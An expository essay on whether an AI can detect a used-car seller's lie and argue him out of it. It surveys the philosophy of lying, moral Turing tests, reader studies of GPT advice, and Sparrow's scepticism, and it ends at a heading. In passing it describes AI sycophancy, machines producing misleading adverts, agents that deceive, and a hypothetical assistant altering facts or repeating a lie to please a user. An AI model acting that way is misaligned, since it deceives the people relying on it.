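# Can a machine recognise deception and persuade a person that lying is wrong?

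## What the machine would have to do

To talk someone out of a lie, a person has to notice the lie, have some idea of why the other person told it, and find reasons the liar can accept. People often do this for one another, with mixed success. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that converse in ordinary language now give moral advice too. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system that could properly talk someone out of a lie would be morally competent or just a good imitation.

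Suppose a buyer asks the owner of a used car whether it has ever been in an accident. Two years ago the owner drove it into the back of a van and paid a garage to straighten the frame, but he says, "No, never." He has asked an AI assistant to help with the sale, and it can read the whole exchange. The assistant may also have the garage's invoice, or it may have only what the owner says.

The assistant would have to recognise that the seller is lying, respond to what buyer and seller may expect of each other in a car sale, and give the seller reasons not to lie. These tasks are separate, and a machine could manage one and fail at the rest. For example, software that flags the word "never" as a probable lie offers the seller no argument, and a chatbot that argues well for honesty may direct its argument at a seller who told the truth.

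### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this the traditional definition and lists four conditions for it, all of which the seller meets. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

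Actual falsehood is not among the conditions, and small changes to the case bring out why. Suppose the crash happened under a previous owner, who hid it. The seller says the same words, they are just as false, and the buyer ends up with the same weak frame. But he believes what he says, so he has made an honest mistake and told no lie. The reverse can happen as well. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although his statement was true. (Some philosophers disagree and make falsity a further condition.)

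A machine can use an insurer's records to check whether the car crashed, but the records cannot establish whether the seller lied, because that depends on what he believed when he spoke. Success at checking facts is therefore poor evidence that a machine can detect lies.

To deceive someone is to intentionally make them believe something false, whether by a lie, an omission or a misleading truth. A lie counts as deception only if it is believed. If the buyer has already seen the invoice, the seller's "never" is still a lie, but it does not deceive the buyer.

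Suppose the seller instead answers, "I never had any trouble with it." This is true, because the car has run perfectly since the repair, but he says it because he expects the buyer to conclude that there was no accident. This is usually called paltering. The materials in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) use a similar case, in which a car has twice failed to start and a buyer asks, "Has this car ever had problems?" The seller is lying if he replies that it never has, and paltering if he replies that it drives smoothly and started without difficulty last week in bitter cold. In another version, the buyer remarks that the car seems to have had no mechanical problems, and the seller says nothing. Rogers and colleagues call that silence a lie by omission. On the traditional definition it cannot be a lie, because the seller has stated nothing, though he has still intentionally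 left a false belief in place.

A machine that only checks each sentence for falsehood will miss statements that are true but misleading. A machine could also produce such statements. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked people to judge an imaginary marketing machine that never gives false information but still designs profitable, misleading advertisements.

Philosophers argue more about whether lying requires any intent to deceive. Thomas Carson thinks it does not. One of his examples is a student who has cheated and tells the dean that he has not. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but he denies it because the dean punishes only those who confess. He does not expect anyone to believe him, yet many people would say that he lied. Carson's *Liar Liar* (2008) replaces the intent to deceive with a requirement that the liar warrant the truth of what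 he says, which means giving a kind of guarantee. Critics reply that a guarantee makes little sense when both sides know the statement is false, so Carson's definition may not count the student's denial as a lie. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, notes that the traditional view, which requires intent to deceive, may at least capture the type of lie that mainly interests philosophers. The used-car seller's lie is of that type. He wants the buyer to believe him and he vouches for what he says, so he is lying on either account.

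### What buyer and seller expect

To lie to the buyer, the seller needed some grasp of her mind. He had to know that she had not seen the invoice, that accidents worried her, and that a flat "never" would reassure her. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend *theory of mind*. The assistant would need it for both parties. It would have to work out what the seller believes to tell his lie from a mistake, and what the buyer will conclude to see what is wrong with "I never had any trouble with it". It would also have to work out the seller's motive, because a man who fears losing the sale needs a different argument from one who is ashamed of his driving.

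Researchers have already built software with a limited form of this ability. Sarkadi and colleagues describe earlier agents that model another agent's mind under uncertainty and use that model to deceive. People also readily attribute minds to machines. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links users' willingness to credit chatbots with moral qualities to a broader human tendency to infer mental states in nonhuman things. A user's impression that the assistant understands is therefore weak evidence that it does.

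Knowing what people may expect requires knowing their groups' norms as well as what is in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for a group's members. Shared norms lead people to expect things of one another, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* calls these normative expectations reciprocal. *Norms in the Wild*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cristina Bicchieri's book, explains that the philosopher distinguishes normative expectations, which concern what people think others ought to do and hold them to, from empirical expectations, which are predictions based on what people do.

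A used-car buyer may predict that the seller will hide something and still hold him to an honest answer. If she later finds the invoice, she will be angry but not surprised. When the seller protests that everyone in the business does it, he may be right about how sellers can be expected to behave, but he has not shown that buyers have released him from telling the truth. His protest still has some force. On Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they have the right expectations of others, so a seller who thinks he is the only honest one has lost part of his motive. An assistant that ignored this would not be answering his objection.

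What the parties are entitled to expect also varies within a single sale. Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he does not guarantee that it is true, and on Carson's view he is not lying. The seller's claim that he cannot take a penny less may be a statement of this kind, but his answer about the accident is not, because the buyer asked in order to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a hearer has a right to expect that a speaker believes what he asserts. A machine that could not recognise these differences would either criticise the seller for haggling or excuse his deception about the frame.

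### Reasons, threats and manipulation

If the assistant gets this far, it then has to get the seller to take his answer back. It could do that in many ways without showing him that anything was wrong with the answer. For example, it could threaten to report him or offer him a reward, such as a better position for his advertisement. Either would change the consequences of the lie for him without changing his opinion of lying.

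To persuade by reasons, the assistant instead gives the seller considerations that bear on whether to lie and lets him weigh them. It might point out that the buyer is relying on his word, or that a straightened frame may give way in the next collision. He can examine, dispute and perhaps accept these considerations, whatever ultimately makes lying wrong. "She could sue you" is a harder case. It is relevant and possibly true, and he can weigh it too, but it is a reason to avoid getting caught. It gives him no reason to be honest once he is sure that the buyer will never find out, so a seller who tells the truth because of it has not learned that lying is wrong.

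Manipulation is the remaining danger, and it is the hardest to define. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people would ordinarily call manipulative, among them exaggerating the advantages of one choice, nagging, stoking a fear, and making a person doubt his own judgement so that he relies on yours. An AI assistant could do any of these to the seller. Theorists disagree about what the tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, others that it is a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in an influential account, treat it as hidden influence. That account fits subtle wording well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target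 can hardly fail to notice them.

Almost any moral argument with the seller will make him feel some guilt. The encyclopedia entry lists making a person feel guilty as a manipulation tactic, but says it may not be manipulation when the act in question is seriously immoral. A sensible test is whether the guilt is based on facts. If the buyer has told the seller that her children will ride in the back, the assistant may remind him of that. If the assistant invents the children to make him feel guilty, it is deceiving him.

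### How a language model comes to give moral answers

The most likely candidate for the assistant's role is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that answers in ordinary language. An LLM is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. During pretraining, developers feed the model text on the scale of the internet and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. This text includes a great deal of argument about lies, promises and bad bargains. Developers then train the model on examples of requests with suitable answers, a step called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further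 training makes the kind they prefer more probable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* credits this last step with bringing models' moral preferences closer to human ones, but also describes a side effect called sycophancy, in which models produce answers that appeal to the people judging them at the expense of the truth. A seller who wants to hear that a little discretion is normal in business invites this kind of answer.

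Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the training just described was enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning", although many researchers once expected to have to write a moral theory into the program or build some mechanical equivalent of the way people learn morality. They include four abilities in moral reasoning: identifying the morally relevant facts (there was a crash, and the buyer asked about it), turning them into moral considerations (she will rely on a false answer), weighing those against others (the seller needs the money), and recommending an action that fits the weighing.

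The same history explains why a good answer does not show what kind of system produced it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), following Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is the production of morally acceptable answers or acts, while competence is the capacity to produce them because of the considerations that make them right. Two assistants that both advise the seller to disclose the crash perform identically in this case, even if one's advice depends on the buyer's question and the state of the frame, and the other's depends on how often the words "used car" and "accident" came before such advice in the training text.

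Altering the case may show whether the machine is responding to what matters morally. Libert and colleagues hold that a coherent set of verdicts stays the same when only the wording changes, but responds to changes in the morally relevant facts. If the advice flips when the seller calls the crash "a bump", something other than morality was driving it. If the buyer has already read the invoice and the assistant still warns that she is about to be misled, that is also a bad sign.

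Some definitions of moral competence put less emphasis on reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgements that suit the context, and adds that applying the term to LLMs at all is contested. A machine could meet this definition without anyone establishing why it made its judgements. People who disagree about moral machines are therefore partly disagreeing about what the term means.

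### Three views of the machine

The rest of the disagreement is about the machines, and it is old. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* notes that, after centuries of work, scholars still debate what makes for moral intelligence and whether being human is one of the criteria. Three positions cover most of the ground:

- A machine that reliably recognises the seller's lie, reads the situation correctly and argues well against it is morally competent, whatever goes on inside it.
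- A machine can only imitate morality, because it lacks something that moral understanding requires, such as feelings or a life in which being lied to matters.
- The answer depends on whether the reasons that the machine gives the seller are the ones that guide what it says and does.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar lean towards the last of these when they object that existing tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones.

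An assistant fails by any standard if it cannot tell the seller's lie from an honest mistake, or cannot work out why he lied and what the buyer was entitled to expect. Beyond that, people with different views will look for different evidence. Someone who thinks that performing the task well is enough will want to know whether a liar could accept the machine's arguments, and whether people who hear them become more honest. Someone who thinks that the machine must base its verdict on good reasons will ask whether its reasons are sound, and whether the verdict changes when they no longer apply. The sceptic can grant all of this and still ask whether anything in the machine cares that the buyer gets the truth. The machine's own honesty also matters, because a seller who catches it misleading him has a reason to ignore it.

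## The view that doing it well is enough

People who hold this view would judge the assistant in the car sale by what it says and does, as they would judge a human go-between. They can cite a famous test, a detailed account of moral competence, and several experiments in which readers liked a machine's moral advice at least as much as a person's.

### Turing's test applied to morals

The test comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He argues that using the ordinary meanings of the words to answer "Can machines think?" would amount to holding an opinion poll, which would be absurd, so he replaces the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong.

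In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test. In the simplest version, the conversation is restricted to morality, and a machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators cannot pick it out more often than chance. The test's main attraction is that nobody has to agree on ethical standards first, a point included in the long quotation from the proposal in *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest*, an online forum thread. A Kantian and a utilitarian can run the test together even if they disagree about why the seller should mention the crash.

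The three philosophers doubted their own test because it rewards conversation. A machine could talk well about honesty and then write the seller a misleading advertisement. They therefore described a version based on conduct, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) reproduces. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to identity removed. One description might say that an agent left the crash out of the advertisement, the other that an agent refused to write it without the crash. The machine fails if the interrogator can pick it out.

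But a machine could also give itself away by behaving better than people do. If human sellers usually leave out the crash and the machine never does, interrogators will soon learn to spot it, and it will fail because it is honest. The philosophers proposed a comparative version to fix this, in which the interrogator says whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if it is not judged the worse of the two. This removes the penalty for good behaviour, but the machine still only has to match the human in the pair, so it could pass by being no worse than a dishonest car seller. Allen and colleagues mention the same worry about the version based on conduct, where matching humans may be too low a standard.

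Contributors to the forum thread add that a psychopath could pass the conversational test, and that a decent machine could fail it by saying something unpopular. The possibility of a psychopath passing is a good reason to distrust talk but a weaker reason to distrust conduct, because people usually find out that a charming talker is dishonest from how he behaves.

### What there is to do well

A pass in a Turing-style test does not show which abilities produced it. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They based the list on what ordinary people expect of one another, and they say it does not determine what "true"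 moral competence is. They predict that if a robot seems to have the norms and at least one of the other elements, people will treat it as a moral agent that has some rights and obligations and can be blamed.

Human norms depend heavily on context, change over time and form loose hierarchies. In the car sale, the assistant would have to distinguish haggling from deception and connect the narrow rule about disclosing crashes with broader values such as fairness. The vocabulary includes words for norms, for violations and for responses to them, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. Without these words, the assistant could not tell the seller what was wrong with his answer or discuss his excuses.

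Moral cognition begins with noticing that someone has broken a norm, but judging the person takes more. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people think she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room makes it look like an accident. The assistant would have to judge the seller's "No, never" in the same way, since it could be a lie or an honest mistake. To decide how much he is to blame, it would also have to consider what he could have done instead, such as showing the buyer the invoice.

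Malle and Scheutz do not think the machine needs emotions for any of this. They argue that people can make moral judgements without much feeling, and that there is no compelling evidence that feeling is necessary. But they expect problems with how the machine delivers its judgements, because people want wrongdoing to be met with some concern and may find a coldly worded judgement upsetting.

Decision and action require a separate ability. Young children notice many violations of norms but often struggle to build those norms into their own plans. Similarly, an assistant that condemns the seller's lie might still repeat it when he asks for a friendly reply to the buyer. Malle and Scheutz look for signs that the machine makes a reasoned choice. It considers the available options, looks for relevant information, weighs it, and settles on an action that it can revise if it learns something new.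 They do not require free will in a deep metaphysical sense or the ability to feel another's pain. On their account, people recognise caring by what an agent attends to, prioritises and helps with, so the assistant could show that it cares about the buyer by checking whether the repaired frame is safe.

The last element, communication, includes criticising other people and explaining oneself. The assistant would have to raise the lie with a man who probably thinks of the assistant as a tool, and Malle and Scheutz warn that people do not always welcome moral criticism from those they regard as low in status. It would also have to explain its own mistakes properly. "I misread the invoice" is a reasonable excuse for giving the buyer a wrong date. It would be an evasion if the assistant had changed the date on purpose to please the seller, because people expect a reason for an intentional act.

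A machine can have some of these elements without the others. This makes the view easier to test, because a critic can ask which ones a particular experiment examined.

### The argument from how people judge one another

Suppose the seller's sister notices the lie, sees that he is worried about money, and talks him out of it by telling him that the buyer is relying on his word. Her family think she has good moral sense, based on what she says and does. None of them has examined her brain or established what goes on in her mind when she thinks about honesty.

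The argument for machines is that people credit one another with moral competence based on what they say and do, so an assistant that provides the same evidence should get the same credit, unless someone can explain why it matters what the assistant is made of. A critic who also wants proof of something behind the behaviour is asking for something that nobody checks for in the sister.

In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Bohn defends the test as a good sufficient test of whether an AI can act morally. Passing is enough to show that it can, but failing need not prove anything, so a decent machine that fails because it says something unpopular is not a counterexample. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replied in a paper that contrasts the moral test with Turing's own, and Bohn answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

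The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about a machine's inner life, since nobody has that certainty about other people either. It is a weaker reason to give an answer the same weight whoever produces it. An examiner who learns that a student has seen a thousand model essays sets a new question, though he doesn't conclude that the student is ignorant. LLMs have trained on far more moral argument than any student could read. A good answer about a familiar kind of lie is therefore weaker evidence from an LLM than from the sister, and we can say so without looking inside either of them.

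People also check one another's good behaviour to some extent. They notice if someone is honest only when watched, or gives different advice to friends and strangers. If the sister turned out to have sold a damaged car herself last year, her family might revise their opinion of her. So the comparison with people supports judging a machine on a long and varied record, but gives little support to judging it on a single good conversation.

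### What readers make of machine advice

Three experiments give this view some support. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, published in 2024, a representative sample of 299 US adults rated the quality of moral evaluations without knowing that some came from people and some from OpenAI's LLM GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's moral reasoning higher than people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, much as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared might happen to a machine that outdid people.

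Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how readers' guesses about whether a person or a model wrote a moral judgement relate to their agreement with it. They used 60 scenarios from moral psychology, from waiting for a promotion before buying a computer to pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario and a justification. Then 230 new participants each read about 45 of these answers, guessed the source for a small bonus, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the earlier version, and 71% when they came from people and the later one.

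Participants agreed more with people than with the machine about trivial matters. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more with the machine, although this preference was statistically significant only for the newer version. Overall, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not they were right about the source. Some apparently approved of a machine's answer while believing that a human had written it.

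That finding could have another explanation. The researchers did not assign beliefs about the source, so a participant may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the answer. The newer version's success in the hardest dilemmas is also difficult to interpret. The newer version endorsed direct harm less often than people did, and many participants also opposed direct harm. Because the measure of agreement combined the verdict with the justification, participants may have liked the verdict more than the reasoning. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the answers by moral position, and they call their results a snapshot of a generation of models that newer ones have surpassed.

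The researchers also tested how much style mattered. Another run of GPT-3.5 rewrote the older version's answers as one or two short sentences with a few spelling mistakes. Detection fell below 60%, still above chance, and the machine had no advantage in the hardest dilemmas. Length and typing errors affected readers' guesses about the source but did not predict agreement, so readers were not simply rewarding tidy prose. But cutting a justification to under 120 characters removes reasons as well as polish, so this test cannot show whether readers had valued the reasons or the polish.

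*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares the machine with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. It uses 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which Appiah answers readers' letters. All the letters appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned his answers in training. The researchers also showed the model one of his replies so that it could match his style.

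The 187 raters in their pilot study were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 18 experts, who included academics, four pastors and a rabbi. None knew who had written the replies they judged. Those who rated single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale scored GPT-4 0.11 points higher, which is not a reliable difference. Those who chose between two replies preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. Most of this preference came from the online participants, who chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and the students 51.3%, neither reliably different from an even split. Since only 11 experts made these choices, the study cannot show that experts consider the machine better than Appiah, or even equally good. It does show that they did not find its advice obviously worse, which is still impressive.

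In the main experiment, 642 people recruited online each considered five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both replies, with the sources named | Which reply was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both replies, with the sources hidden | Which reply was more useful | 53.7% |

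The question changed between the first two rows, so the increase doesn't establish that people came round to AI advice once they had read some. Someone may find a machine's reply more useful and still prefer to consult a person, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may explain part of the increase. The last two rows are a fair comparison, and naming the sources lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points. Because the researchers controlled who saw the labels, this result is better evidence of a bias against AI than the guesses that Garcia and colleagues collected.

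In four dilemmas, the AI did worse once people had read its reply. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract. This weakness matters when an assistant's user needs to hear that he should tell the buyer about the crash.

### What else would have to hold

All these studies measure how readers judge an answer. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by polling people on the meaning of a word. Asking people to judge particular pieces of advice is more sensible, but their approval would show that the machine was competent only if several other things were also true.

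Ratings can show that advice is good only if readers can recognise bad advice. Suppose a fluent reply told the seller that "I never had any trouble with it" is honest because it is true. A reader who missed the problem might give the reply six out of seven. Meincke and colleagues did not include deliberately flawed replies to test whether raters caught them, so a high score in their study could reflect good advice or undemanding readers. The expert panel makes undemanding readers a less likely explanation, but the panel was small.

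The approval would also have to be for the moral content, and Meincke and colleagues point out that their raters judged the advice and the writing together. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a survey of 758 people who read moral dilemmas and imagined asking an LLM for advice. Those who saw the LLM as more autonomous and intentional also tended to see it as more capable of moral judgement. So did those who found it more likeable or more intelligent, even though likeability and intelligence had no significant association with seeing it as an agent. The survey cannot show that likeability causes people to see an LLM as capable of moral judgement, and the participants only imagined the conversations. Still, if a pleasant manner is enough to make an adviser seem moral, high ratings are weaker evidence that its moral advice is good.

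Finally, the task in the experiments would have to resemble the assistant's job. A person who writes to The Ethicist describes a problem and wants guidance, while the car seller has not admitted to any problem and wants help with a sale. The assistant would have to notice the lie without being told about it, raise it with the seller, and refuse to repeat it to the buyer. In Malle and Scheutz's terms, the studies examined written moral communication and some moral cognition. None of them required a machine to act on its own advice. They also don't show whether the advice would make a liar more honest, which would take a different kind of experiment.

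A better trial would follow an assistant through many sales. In some the seller would be lying, in others he would be honestly mistaken, and in a few he would press the assistant to help him mislead the buyer. If the assistant behaved well throughout, that would be much stronger evidence than any of these studies contain.

### What success would prove

People who think that doing it well is enough can mean different things by it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three interpretations of Turing's test, and each has a moral counterpart. On a behaviourist interpretation, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. By analogy, an assistant that reliably behaved as a morally competent adviser would be one. On an inductive interpretation, success is evidence that the machine has, or at least imitates, the relevant features of a thinking human,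 and later evidence can outweigh it. On a response-dependence interpretation, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing. Readers' ratings would matter most on the moral version of this interpretation, though its defenders would still have to say whose reactions count. A buyer who has relied on the assistant throughout a sale can judge it better than someone who has read one paragraph.

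The inductive version is the easiest to defend because it treats good performance as a serious reason to call the assistant competent, but lets people change their minds if the advice turns out to depend on whether the seller says "crash" or "bump". The behaviourist, by contrast, has to call a perfect fraud morally competent for as long as the fraud lasts.

None of these versions requires the machine to be conscious or to deserve blame when it goes wrong. Malle and Scheutz separate moral competence from moral agency. Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and aim for machines that act as if they were moral agents. They disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. For the buyer, success would mean being able to rely on the assistant to get her the truth about the frame. A sceptic may reply that she is relying on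 a very good imitation. People who think that doing it well is enough can leave open whether the assistant cares about her, because they do not think the answer affects its competence.

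## The view that a machine can only imitate morality

A sceptic can accept that readers find GPT-4's moral advice as useful as a philosopher's and still deny that GPT-4 has any grasp of morality. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Carissa Véliz, both writing in 2021, deny that machines can be moral. Sparrow thinks a machine lacks the kind of life that gives a person's moral advice its weight, while Véliz thinks it lacks the ability to feel.

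This lack might be said to prevent the assistant in the car sale from acting for moral reasons and answering for its conduct, from understanding why lying is wrong, or from persuading the seller that it is. People often treat these as a single claim, but an argument for one may give no support to the others.

### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and argues mainly through three invented cases. In "Life-support", Adam must decide on the medical care of his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a moral philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what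 is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and is torn. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam consults it, follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

In "Compound interest", Brian uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost him. In "Engine trouble", Charles takes his car to a garage that a friend recommends and accepts the engineer's diagnosis without thinking about it further. Sparrow expects readers to find nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do, but to see Adam's behaviour as a caricature of moral reasoning.

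He says the difference is that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum or diagnose Charles's engine and get the same answer. If the advice is wrong, Brian and Charles can console themselves that they made a sensible choice, but Adam cannot, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, whoever recommended it.

Sparrow thinks that the quality of a person's thinking is part of getting a moral question right. Following Gaita, he treats shallowness and sentimentality as ways of being wrong, not just as causes of wrong answers. He does not mean that ethics is a matter of opinion. Adam cannot make his choice right by approving of it, and two people in his position cannot both be right if they choose opposite things.

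The car seller could therefore let the assistant calculate a fair price, as Brian would, or rely on a mechanic's opinion of the frame, as Charles would, but he would have to decide for himself whether to lie to the buyer. The same would be true if his adviser were human. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a panel of ethicists and simply done what they said. The three cases give good reason to think that nobody can make a moral decision for someone else. Sparrow needs a further argument to show that a machine is a worse adviser than a person.

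### Who is giving the advice

That argument is about moral authority. Sparrow agrees that asking for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously. Adam might ask factual questions, such as how well his father would live after treatment, or theoretical ones, which someone could help with by explaining expected utility or virtue ethics. Sparrow concedes that theoretical advice is worth the same whatever its source, but says that it is all too often "motivationally inert". The most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar decision and can show Adam what is at stake in it.

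Sparrow says that people with moral authority "stand behind" their words, a phrase he takes from Gaita. Their lives show that they know what they are talking about, and their faces and voices show that they are serious. This is why, according to Sparrow, the same sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel, and why nobody can teach ethics with a short handout telling students to be honest and to respect people. A machine has no such life and no expressive face, so Sparrow thinks it can advise only as a book can. He adds that nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and concludes that machines can be neither.

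Suppose the assistant tells the seller that lying is wrong. He has known this since childhood, but he might listen if it came from an uncle who once hid a fault in a car and lost a friend over it, because the uncle has felt the temptation and lived with the consequences. If the uncle still lied to buyers, his hypocrisy would make him much less persuasive. Nobody has ever betrayed the assistant, and it has never needed the money. It can describe betrayal well because its training text includes many accounts of it, but it is passing on what other people went through and cannot honestly claim a past like the uncle's.

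### Advice from strangers, books and tea towels

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers Sparrow with a new version of "Life-support". An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant. Since nobody knew his father better than he did, he turns to Hal, who knows him best. He asks what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, and he accepts that the responsibility is still his. Gogoshin does not think readers will criticise this Adam.

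The reply shows that a machine could have something useful to tell Adam even if the problem belongs to him. If the right answer depends partly on his character and history, an adviser who knows them well has an advantage, and that adviser could be a machine. The reply is less helpful in the car seller's case, because a machine that predicted his choices perfectly might predict that he would rather keep the lie. Gogoshin recognises that a good adviser should also raise considerations that the person has missed or underrated, but Hal's knowledge of Adam does not guarantee that it can do this.

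Gogoshin also objects that dilemmas are a small part of moral life, and that most wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention in people who could have worked out what was right. This is a fair criticism of Sparrow's choice of cases, and it fits the seller, who knows he is lying. But it also makes Sparrow's remark about inert advice more worrying, because if the seller's trouble is that he is not moved by what he already knows, an adviser whose words do not move people is of little use to him.

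In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller breaks Sparrow's argument into three premises and offers counterexamples to each:

- **We need a face, a body or a tone of voice to judge whether someone is wise and trustworthy.** Møller replies that readers judge these qualities in authors they have never met. A paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can also give advice that is plainly wise.
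- **We must judge those qualities ourselves before we can recognise a moral authority.** Møller replies that people sensibly take advice from a friend of a friend, whom they know only by recommendation.
- **We should follow moral advice only from a moral authority.** Møller imagines Henry, a devout Christian who is so shy that few people know how good his moral judgement is. His family follow his advice, and they are right to.

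The examples of the books and the veteran refute the premise about faces and voices. The other two are weaker objections than they seem, because each ultimately depends on an experienced person. Henry has no air of authority, but he has tried for years to live by his values, which is a large part of what Sparrow means by authority. Møller himself lists relevant moral experience among the credentials of a good adviser, and a machine that has never had to choose between honesty and money would struggle to show that it has any.

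Gogoshin's best example, a tea towel with a moral message on it, comes from Sparrow. Someone might read the message without knowing who put it there or why, think it over and decide to live by it. She would be relying on her own judgement of the message, not on anybody's life or character. This refutes the claim that moral words need an authority behind them before they can rightly move anyone. Sparrow can still say that moral words move people more often when they have an authority behind them.

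Sparrow's argument gives the seller a good reason not to take a machine's word on a moral question. If he accepts that lying to the buyer is wrong merely because the assistant says so, he is relying on moral testimony, and it matters a great deal whether the assistant deserves his trust. But if the assistant points out that the buyer asked about accidents because she cannot inspect the frame herself, he can check this against what he knows and see why it counts against lying. Sparrow's argument gives him little reason to ignore a consideration he can assess for himself, whether it comes from a machine or an uncle.

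### Whether a machine can give a reason at all

Sparrow has since defended a stronger claim that would block this answer. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot assert anything, and that their output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a human vouches for it. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it if challenged and to act consistently with it. One of Brandom's examples is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to. Another is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. People can use the parrot to detect red things, but it has not made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI output is like the squawk.

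The argument is strongest for claims the seller cannot check. If the assistant tells him that a straightened frame may give way in a collision, he needs someone to be answerable for that claim, such as an engineer or the company that supplies the assistant. The argument is much weaker for "she is relying on your word". Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can turn a machine's output into a proper judgement by taking responsibility for it. The seller can do this himself once he has thought about the sentence and found it true, and the reason is then his own even if the words came from a machine.

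Their starting point, that machines cannot be responsible for anything, is also open to dispute. They take it as widely agreed and derive the rest from it. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, suggests that accepted theories exclude talking machines partly because philosophers built human-centred assumptions into those theories.

### Véliz's moral zombies

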